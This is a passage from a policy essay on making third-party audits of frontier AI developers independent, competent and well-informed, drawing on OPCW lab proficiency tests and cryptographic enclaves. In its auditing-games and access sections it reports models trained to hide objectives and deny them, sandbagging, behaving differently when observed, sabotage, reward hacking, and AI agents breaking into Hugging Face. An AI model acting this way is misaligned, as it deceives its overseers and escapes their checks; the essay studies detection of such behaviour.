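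Repeat measurements need some redesign for AI audits. If checkers repeat a random 20 per cent of readings, an auditor who falsifies *n* of them escapes a repeat with probability 0.8^*n*, which is about 11 per cent for ten readings. Six AI companies audited once a year would produce six reports. If checkers repeated a fifth of the reports, a single false one would have an 80 per cent chance of escaping. Repeating a fifth of the tests within every audit would deter cheating much better. In one respect this is easier than in Gujarat, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, whereas waste water flows away. But nobody can remeasure a judgement such as whether managers took a safety warning seriously, so an accuracy bonus couldn't cover it.

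Reputation may not be enough to keep auditors reliable without these reforms. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that in the United States, even very concentrated markets haven't kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

The fall in emissions also depended on a regulator that punished the worst offenders. An honest AI audit would inform outsiders even without penalties, but it would probably change a developer's conduct only if a regulator, customer or insurer acted on the findings.

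### Two sets of safeguards

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes rules for most of the five parts of independence. Lead auditors may not hold shares in the company they check, and the rest of the team must disclose any they hold. Audit firms must keep assurance separate from consulting, and their pay may not depend on the result. The paper calls this last rule insufficient, because an auditor may still expect future contracts to depend on favourable findings, and it calls for progress on other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. Some of its contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that assess AI companies, so they have a stake in the market they describe.

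The paper recommends public registers of interests and cooling-off periods for people who leave an auditor to join a developer, or the reverse. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. A company could correct factual errors at fixed points in the process, and the final record would include its objections and the auditor's replies.

A second set of safeguards concerns *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter from an association of evaluation organisations, with more than 100 signatories. It sets five conditions:

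1. Evaluators keep full editorial control, and they disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and don't make any payment depend on their findings.
2. Each developer embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only within a time limit and only to protect such things as intellectual property, privacy and security.
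4. Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that they can count on even after unflattering findings.
5. Evaluators have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

These conditions are strongest on editing and access, but they still let the developer choose its evaluators and pay them directly. The letter calls for dependable funding without naming a source, and it sets no rule on cooling-off periods. An arrangement could therefore meet all five conditions and still lack the two central features of the Gujarat reform, assignment of auditors by an outside party and payment from a common fund.

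### The White House accord and the Illinois law

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

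Each company hires its own auditor under these commitments, and none of the dated promises covers publication, editing or reappointment. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, calls for rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits, so they could profit from stricter requirements. Undercutting is still a real danger, since Gujarat's plants paid 24,000 rupees for a job that cost far more to do properly. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, so the rules may yet tighten.

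State laws are binding, but most don't require an audit. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on incident reports and published safety plans. Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. From the start of 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries (*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026).

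The Illinois law requires large developers to be audited, while the accord leaves audits optional. But a developer still hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules. Those audits were compulsory too, and a plant that failed to submit one risked closure. Illinois will have far fewer companies to watch, so each audit may get more scrutiny. Before the first audits are due, legislators could still require an outside party to assign auditors or a common fund to pay them.

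An independent auditor also needs a worthwhile question to answer. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by Miranda Bogen and colleagues for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group.

### Evaluators inside the companies

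Companies and evaluators make a practical case for embedding. In the past, outsiders tested a model's final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while the developer is using it internally. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is sound.

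Confidentiality is another reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, so the company shows it to outsiders who then publish their conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says outside assessors bring new methods but can't replace internal teams, who know the systems best. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, defended the accord's layers of auditing as a way to build public confidence. Voluntary arrangements can also start quickly. A team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, was getting access at Anthropic by mid-October 2026, more than a year before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

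The METR arrangement protects editorial independence well. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what its six evaluators publish. METR appears to have had a weaker position in its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models but kept approval over non-public evidence. Anthropic's criteria also exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, though the company still decides whom to admit.

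Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to provide embedded evaluators. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. The two were already business partners, having announced a joint group in December 2025 to help large firms adopt Anthropic's Claude models. This partnership appears to breach the Evaluator Forum's first condition, which excludes evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Anthropic has been open about the problem of payment, and *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

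On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, and it presents these agreements as fulfilling its part of the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. If that is right, the episode shows that a developer under a voluntary commitment keeps enough control to narrow evaluators' access without dismissing anyone or changing a report.

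Regular publication would make it harder for a company to hide a problem. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising urgent concerns. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

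Critics doubt that the companies' terms are good enough. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, an article for the legal publication Just Security, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. CDT warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and could overlook the most serious risks or the harms that affect people most. But CDT accepts in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that outside assessment could reduce the conflicts of interest in internal reviews, and Bogen signed the Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity. The dispute is therefore mostly about terms. The critics have the stronger case on selection and payment, since even Anthropic concedes the point about payment.

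Evaluators who are embedded in a developer's office may also come to see things the way its staff do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome much of this bias, but the auditors in Gujarat spent only about three days a year at each plant, while an embedded evaluator may spend months with the same colleagues. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new team would have to learn the company's systems.

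### Former employees, invested donors and government institutes

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) maps the links between AI companies, their investors, charities and the Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. It argues that money and staff move so freely among these groups that the evaluators' independence may be only apparent. It borrows a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, in which staff list every possible conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less.

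An evaluator's staff may have worked for the developer they are checking. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Miles Brundage, who led work on *Frontier AI Auditing*, moved from a senior advisory post at OpenAI to an auditing institute, a move discussed in Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. Former staff know how a developer works and where its weak points may be. They may also own its shares, have friends there or hope to go back. Others leave in anger, which gives the developer an excuse to dismiss their findings.

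A past job at the developer is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to whether an assessor will favour or oppose it. Shares and future jobs matter more, because the developer's success or goodwill can still reward the assessor. Someone who hopes to join the developer next year is a bigger worry than someone who left five years ago and sold every share. *Frontier AI Auditing* would let people who recently left the developer do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit, which seems a reasonable compromise while experts are scarce. Selling shares can take time, though, because many AI companies aren't listed on a stock exchange. An evaluator that employs many of the developer's former staff can count as independent if its leaders hold no shares in the developer and cooling-off periods apply to moves in both directions.

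Suppose an investor who owns $1 billion of a developer's shares gives $5 million to a charity that evaluates the developer. A critical report that lowered the share price by 1 per cent would cost the investor $10 million, twice the grant. The charity could still meet the specific minimums in the Evaluator Forum's first condition, because the developer doesn't own, pay or do business with it. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell.

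Bak-Coleman's map shows that donors have an opportunity to influence evaluators, but not that any of them changed a finding. A donor's motives can also conflict. Many people fund AI evaluation because they fear the technology, and might welcome an alarming report even if it cost them money. Outsiders can't tell which motive will be stronger, so it is sensible to treat money from a developer's large investors like money from the developer itself. An evaluator that relies on one such donor isn't independent, but one with several unrelated funders, and grants that nobody can withdraw after an unfavorable report, has a much better claim to independence.

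A government institute avoids most of these problems, because taxpayers fund it and a developer can't dismiss it. It may still need the developer's consent to test unreleased models, and its staff may hope for jobs in the industry. The larger problem arises when its government wants the country's own companies to win. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's centre for AI standards, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

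A government institute can be independent of the companies it checks but still not be neutral, because its government has a stake in which country's companies benefit from its findings. It can still serve the domestic public well, particularly if the law protects its director and requires it to publish. But an American institute, for example, would have a motive to go easy on American models and be severe with Chinese ones. The Chinese government would therefore have much more reason to believe the institute when it found fault with an American model than when it cleared one.

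## Competence and how outsiders can recognise it

An assessor with no ties to the developer or to either government is still useless if it can't find what the prover has hidden. Contracts and accounts may reveal a conflict of interest, but they don't reveal a lack of skill. Outsiders usually lack the expertise to judge an assessor's skill directly, so they have to rely on substitutes such as qualifications, past employers and certificates, or on tests whose answers the organisers already know.

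### What assessors must be able to do

Checking a data centre's declaration and the company behind it takes at least five kinds of work:

- *Examining chips and firmware.* Firmware is the low-level software built into a device. An examiner has to look for weaknesses in it and confirm that the chip matches its stated design. Baker and colleagues count the comparison of a scanned chip with its design files among the problems that still need research.
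- *Reviewing cryptographic code.* A sound algorithm gives no protection if the code around it is faulty. In 2006 a developer of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, disabled two lines in a cryptographic library. After that the library could produce only about 32,000 different keys of each type and length. The code was public, but almost two years passed before anyone reported the fault.
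- *Testing models.* Testers must bring out abilities and habits that a model doesn't show in ordinary use. According to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that models change their behaviour depending on who seems to be asking. The effect was small on average, but models answered more cautiously when they took the user for an AI company's employee.
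- *Inspecting sites.* An inspector needs to estimate how much power the declared work should use, and to notice equipment or meter readings that don't fit.
- *Judging a company's practices.* This means interviewing staff, reading incident records and working out whether someone who objects to a release can actually delay it.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team should include every role found on the development team, because it can't audit a role that it lacks. This rule makes sense for an audit of a whole company but is too demanding for a narrow check. A team that only compares hashes, for example, doesn't need an expert on training data. Chiodo's rule also means that people can be competent to do a stated task, but not to assess AI in general. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends subcontracting and consortia so that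 specialists from several organisations can work as one team.

### A small field that learns its trade inside the companies

People mostly learn these skills by running large training clusters, designing AI chips or attacking models before release. The leading developers and chip makers own most of the places where this work is done, so a strong CV is both evidence of competence and a reason to doubt independence. A cooling-off period only partly solves this problem, because a former employee's knowledge goes out of date as their ties weaken.

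The conflict is worse for some skills than for others. Banks, universities and security firms employ many cryptographers, and accountants have long judged whether companies follow their own procedures. Far fewer people outside the companies that develop frontier models know how those models are trained and monitored.

The bodies that specialise in assessing frontier AI have a few hundred full-time staff between them, but broader counts of the field are far higher. A British government study in 2024 found 524 firms selling some kind of AI assurance in the United Kingdom, with more than 12,000 employees, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it. The 12,000 figure is a poor guide to how many people could search a frontier model for hidden behaviour.

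Suppose a full audit of one developer takes 30 specialists. Auditing six developers at once would take 180, a large share of a pool of a few hundred. An agreement between states would need even more people, including hardware examiners and site inspectors in at least two countries.

The UK AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded public bodies in the field, has had a budget of about £66 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture plan to put at least $400 million a year between them into embedded evaluation, more than four times as much.

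Blind tests are an alternative to relying on CVs. Someone who has never worked for a developer, or who comes from a country without one, can show competence by finding what the organisers have hidden. Chemists who check for banned weapons have taken such tests since the 1990s.

### How the OPCW tests its laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty that has banned these weapons since 1997. When its inspectors collect samples from a factory or the site of an alleged attack, it can send them to outside laboratories it has designated. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*, any laboratory in a member state may apply for designation. It needs accreditation, meaning that an outside body has formally recognised it as competent for a stated task. It must also keep passing *proficiency tests*, blind tests in which it has to find what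 the organisers have hidden. Newcomers usually begin with an easier test, and the OPCW can pair them with an experienced laboratory for training.

One laboratory usually helps the OPCW prepare the samples and another helps evaluate the results. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals* (Koester, Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) describes the test from the perspective of one participant, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The preparers add several target chemicals to a solid or liquid at 1 to 50 parts per million, and often add diesel fuel or similar substances to make the targets harder to identify. British government scientists who prepared a recent test spent months on quality checks, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*.

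Each participant receives two sets of three items: the sample, a blank of similar material with nothing added, and a control that contains known chemicals. It then has 15 days to report its findings. Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024) adds in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory* that one or two of the targets are often missing from the databases chemists use. No laboratory can prepare by memorising a list, because the treaty bans whole families of chemicals, and the one that includes the nerve agent sarin has hundreds of members.

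A laboratory gets an A for identifying every target, a B for all but one, a C for more than half and a D for less than half. It fails if it reports a chemical that isn't there or sends its report late. An identification counts only if the laboratory provides enough data to support it. OPCW (2026) gives the results of the 58th test, which ended in March 2026 and had seven targets. Twelve of the 25 laboratories competing for a grade received an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D. The Hungarian army's laboratory named all seven chemicals but received a D because it didn't provide enough data for any of them.

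Koester and colleagues recount a near miss at Livermore in the 54th test. Their software matched an unknown substance to a compound in a standard database, with a stated probability of 85 per cent. The chemists made that compound and found it behaved differently from the substance in the sample. Further tests showed that the substance was a breakdown product of mustard gas, with the same atoms as the compound they had made but in a different arrangement. The database entry was wrong, and a laboratory that trusted it would have failed the test. AI assessors face a similar danger when they rely on automated tools they haven't checked.

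To keep its designation, a laboratory normally takes a test every calendar year, and its last three results must be three As, or two As and a B. It can therefore miss only one chemical in three tests. With seven chemicals to find in each test, a laboratory that identifies and documents each one with probability *p* meets this standard with probability *p*²¹ + 21*p*²⁰(1 − *p*), if its misses are independent and it makes no false reports. This is about 36 per cent when *p* is 0.90 and 98 per cent when *p* is 0.99. The rule therefore separates good laboratories from excellent ones, which a single test could not do reliably.

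A laboratory that falls short is suspended or loses its designation, and in either case the OPCW stops sending it real samples. Before the next test, the laboratory must explain its mistakes in writing and report how it has corrected them. A 2015 OPCW decision also lets work on real samples count towards keeping the designation, so busy laboratories don't have to take as many tests.

In March 2026, 29 laboratories in 24 countries held the designation for environmental samples, according to OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026). China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States had two each. The other 19 countries had one each:

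- *Europe:* Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.
- *Elsewhere:* Australia, Brazil, Iran, Japan, Pakistan, Singapore and Türkiye.

Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension. They were probably one of the Indian laboratories and those in Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones whose last three published grades fall below the standard.

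Laboratories from rival countries grade each other in this system. A Chinese military laboratory evaluated the reports of Livermore and 21 other laboratories in one past test, and Livermore served as the evaluator in 2018, according to Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*. In 2025, the OPCW announced that a British defence laboratory would help prepare the samples for a 2026 biomedical test and that the same Chinese laboratory would help evaluate the results. In the 58th test, which South Korean and Spanish laboratories helped run, laboratories from China, Iran, Russia and the United States all earned As.

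Many designated laboratories belong to armed forces or defence ministries, so designation doesn't show that a laboratory is independent of its government. A laboratory that finds every chemical in a test could still lie about a real sample if its government had a stake in the result. The OPCW limits this risk by choosing the laboratories itself and not publishing which ones it used, as it did after the 2018 nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury, England. It can also split a sample between laboratories and compare their results.

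### Searching models for planted faults

The closest AI equivalent is an *auditing game*, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues had four teams search a model for an objective that its makers had trained it to conceal. Developers often refine a model with a *reward model*, an automatic grader that scores its answers. The experimenters wrote documents describing 52 supposed flaws in such graders, then trained their model to exploit the flaws and to deny doing so. The model developed odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. The teams had to find both the habits and their common cause.

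Three of the four teams found the hidden objective within the three days allowed. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer can. Because of this difference in access, the experiment is weak evidence of which team was the most skilled, but it suggests that competent people may fail without adequate access.

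Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that good auditors are too scarce for a statistically meaningful sample. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that could play repeatedly from the same starting point. A single agent solved the original game 13 per cent of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents solved it 42 per cent of the time. The researchers also used the game while developing the agents, so these rates may overstate their ability. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have also made a public copy of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The copy helps research, but it means the same puzzle cannot be used in future blind tests.

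In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released *AuditBench*, a larger set of puzzles made up of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to one country. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, found the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts through ordinary conversation and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. With that tool it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from written descriptions. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and hardly at all when those models also had the stronger training against confessing. An assessor's score would therefore depend heavily on how the organisers built the models. The scoring was also more lenient than the OPCW's, which would fail a chemist who named ten substances to get one right. In *AuditBench*,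 an attempt counted as a success if any of ten guesses was right.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute that penalised false accusations. A team of three or four people prepared five models, and a second team of similar size tried to work out which were *sandbagging*, or hiding an ability during tests. The first team could give the other models suspicious habits, such as frequent use of double negatives. To win, the second team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to each model that was sandbagging and at most 50 per cent to each model that was not, with clear evidence for every accusation.

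After 160 person-hours without permission to retrain the models, the searchers had classified only one of the five correctly. They had flagged all three models that were not trained to deceive and missed one of the two that were. With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain, they got two right, fewer than the two and a half that coin tosses would average. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team is too few to establish general detection rates. The preparers had trained the deception in deliberately, as a dishonest developer might, and accidental faults may be easier to find. Auditing tools have improved since 2025, so a team today might do better. But the result shows that a test containing only deceptive models can make an assessor look far more reliable than it is.

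Companies also use planted faults to test their own procedures. Anthropic gave five models, three of them trained to sabotage its internal work, to a human auditor and an AI agent that ran a lighter version of the company's usual pre-release audit. The three sabotaging models did not try to hide, so the exercise tested only whether the audit could catch easy cases.

### A cross-border test for AI assessors

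An AI version of the OPCW's system would need more puzzles than these games used. If assessors must say whether each of five models is guilty, and pass with four correct answers, one who guesses passes 19 per cent of the time. With 20 models and a pass mark of 15, a guesser passes only 2 per cent of the time, while an assessor with an 80 per cent chance of judging each model correctly passes 80 per cent of the time. The British team had 32 person-hours per model before it could retrain the models. At that rate, a team of four would need about four weeks for 20 models. Organisers could spread the work over several rounds, as the OPCW does.

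The test might work like this:

1. **Preparation.** Two institutes from rival blocs each prepare half of the models. They start from models that anyone can download, so no company has to reveal a secret. They vary the training methods and include innocent models with odd habits.
2. **Search.** Every team gets the same access, computing power and time, on machines that the organisers control. Teams may use AI agents, since they would use them in real work.
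3. **Report.** Teams must give evidence that another expert can reproduce. A correct guess without evidence earns nothing, and a confident false accusation means failure.
4. **Grading.** An institute from a third country marks the reports without knowing who wrote them. Teams can challenge their marks before publication.
5. **Status.** A team qualifies on its last three results, loses its status if it falls short, and must explain its errors before it competes again.

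Other skills need their own puzzles, such as a circuit board with a hidden weakness, cryptographic code with a planted error, or data-centre records with a few false entries. A team would get a separate grade for each skill, and that grade would not measure its other abilities. Judging a company's practices is the hardest skill to test, because nobody can build a fake company with a known safety culture. Organisers could use written cases with actors as employees, but these would be less realistic than a doctored model.

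Splitting the preparation between rivals deals with one way of cheating. An institute could leak its answers to a team from its own country, but that team would still have to solve the other half without help, and its marks would show if it did much better on the leaked half.

The harder problem is that a developer who knows an assessor's methods can train a model to evade them, whereas a chemical doesn't change when chemists learn to detect it. Governments might therefore keep their best methods out of a shared test, and the scores would then understate what their teams can do. Organisers could publish the grades and keep the detailed reports confidential, although the preparers and graders would still learn something about the methods. Organisers would also have to change the puzzles often, because a pass from two years ago is weak evidence that an assessor can check today's models.

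### Accreditation, a profession and an auditor of auditors

A blind test measures performance on known problems. Other forms of recognition give different information, and no single one is enough.

| Form of recognition | What it shows about an assessor | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Blind proficiency test | It recently found hidden faults and did not accuse innocent models | Whether it will report honestly, and whether it can find unfamiliar faults |
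| Accreditation under ISO standards | It has trained staff, sound records and a suitable method for a stated task | Whether it would notice a fault that the method doesn't cover |
| Professional certification, as in the UK plan | An individual has the agreed skills and accepts a code of ethics | Whether the whole team is competent and its employer independent |
| Auditor of auditors | Inspectors have reviewed its past work and can punish poor audits | Whether the inspectors share its blind spots, and whether other countries trust them |

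The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for testing laboratories. National accreditation bodies check a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records against it. Accreditation bodies in China, the United States and many other countries recognise one another's decisions, which makes the system attractive for work across borders. Common Criteria, a scheme for certifying the security of computer products, also uses accredited laboratories. The OPCW requires laboratories to be accredited and to pass its own tests before it designates them. Laboratories that it later suspended had met both requirements, so good procedures evidently don't guarantee good results.

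Accreditation also requires an accepted way of doing the task, and Krywko reports that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations manage AI, and since 2025 ISO/IEC 42006 has covered the bodies that certify those organisations. An auditor that meets ISO/IEC 42006 should be able to judge whether a company assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, but may be unable to find a hidden objective in a model.

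The British government reached a similar view about what should come first. Its roadmap for third-party AI assurance, published in September 2025, treats certifying individual professionals as more promising at this stage than accrediting firms, because the technical standards are immature. The government plans to have a group of professional and standards bodies write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on what information assessors need. It also set aside £11 million for new assurance methods. Certification would help customers distinguish trained assessors from people who have merely adopted the title. But the plan covers AI assurance in general, so a certificate might be too broad to identify the few people able to examine a frontier developer.

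*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation in several tiers, with endorsements for particular specialities, which would fit the five kinds of work better than a single certificate. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve the body's standards, but the body could update its methods as quickly as the private sector does. The paper also recommends that companies, donors, investors and insurers fund published studies of how good the audits are.

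The model for this body is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. In 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed in 2023, it found that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so this figure overstates how common the problem is. Still, these auditors were already professionally qualified and licensed, and many of the faults came to light only because someone checked their work.

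The board has also struggled to inspect auditors abroad. For years China refused to let it inspect Chinese audit firms. It gained full access in 2022, after an American law had threatened to exclude Chinese companies from American exchanges. In its first inspections, of one firm in mainland China and one in Hong Kong, it found serious gaps in seven of the eight audits it reviewed. An American body that oversaw AI auditors would need similar leverage to inspect them in China, and Chinese officials would have the same reason to object. Both governments would accept a joint board more easily, but its inspectors would still have to see the evidence behind each audit, including material that a developer had shown to its auditor in confidence.

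## Seeing enough without exposing secrets

Even an independent and skilled assessor can judge only the evidence that the prover lets it see. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let the investigators work on its premises for six days, and they used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. But the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The investigators therefore could not check the explanation in OpenAI's own report, released the same day, that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model and that the behaviour was then reinforced.

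Limited access can also make a sound test misleading. In another case from the same source, Apollo Research compared snapshots of a model that OpenAI saved during one training run. In a scenario about breaking a promise, a late snapshot favoured the automatic grader over the developer's wishes 87 per cent of the time, up from 40 per cent for an earlier one. An assessor who saw only one snapshot would not know that the rate had risen.

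*Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term *abstraction error* for when an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a wrong conclusion about the whole. The auditor may be right that the main product is safe but miss a riskier model that staff use internally. Or the company may loosen a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the audit.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits by how much confidence they can give, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level gives auditors more access than the one below and leaves less to be taken on trust.

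| Level | What the assessor sees | What it must take on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, which it can question with the safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents, over some weeks | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the systems' internal workings, samples of logs and training data, records of decisions and computing use, and staff interviews, over several months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
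| AAL-3, high | Everything inside all models, continuous monitoring, and any process or person it asks for, over several years | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware samples to take apart, and inspections at short notice by several separate teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

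If an operator claims that its data centre runs only approved models, an AAL-1 assessor can test the model it receives but must trust the operator that customers get the same one. At AAL-2, the assessor can compare statistical signatures of the model it tested and the model customers use. At AAL-3, accounts of computing time would expose a large undeclared training run, unless the operator had corrupted the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to catch even fairly small hidden runs by an operator with a state's resources.

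In January 2026, AAL-1 was already achievable, and the paper's forecast was that AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. The paper described AAL-3 as "very difficult" at the least and AAL-4 as "infeasible", but included a guess that heavy investment might bring them within reach in early and late 2027 respectively. These judgements matter for treaties because a very suspicious party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were high. Only AAL-4 is supposed to be good enough for an agreement between the United States and China.

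Nobody appears to have piloted a full AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit by early December 2026. The evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to AAL-3, because they stay for a long time and see internal work. But AAL-3 also requires funding from outside the company and the authority to examine anything, which their terms don't guarantee. Work has progressed further on one of the tools needed for deeper access, a way to test a secret model with secret questions.

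### How two parties can run a test on secrets neither shows

An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service has to send the developer the test questions, and the developer could then train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements are particularly poor at protecting the evaluator's secrets. These arrangements are also slow, and *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) finds that outside studies typically need long legal agreements, a secure room or tight limits on the questions.

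Confidential computing addresses this problem with an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. The machine's owner can switch the enclave off but should not be able to read its contents. For attestation, the chip signs a hash of the enclave's software with a secret key from the factory. The chip's maker publishes certificates for these keys, so an outsider can tell that a signature came from a genuine chip.

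Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the principle with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running exactly that program, and each send in a number. The enclave announces who is richer and deletes the rest. A test of an AI model works in much the same way:

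1. **Agree.** The developer and the evaluator settle what they will test, what result will come out and who will receive it.
2. **Check the machine.** One of them starts the enclave, and both ask it for the signed hash of its software. Each includes a fresh random number in the request, so the operator can't send back an old answer.
3. **Write the code.** Each side can supply a fake model or fake questions in the right format. The other side uses these to write and try out its own code.
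4. **Inspect the code.** Each side reads the other's code. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, but those parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. **Run.** The model and the questions enter the enclave through encrypted connections. The code runs only after both sides have approved it.
6. **Release.** The agreed result goes to the agreed recipient, and the enclave shuts down and erases everything else.

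The check in step 2 is of little use unless both sides know what software the hash stands for. A matching hash shows that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. Outsiders therefore need to be able to rebuild the program from its published source code and get the same hash. They can't do this for the lowest layers of software, whose code the chip makers keep secret, so both sides have to trust the chip makers about those layers.

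### What the demonstrations established

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes privacy software, tried the method in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and delivering the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest reaching agreement, even though they were all on the same call.

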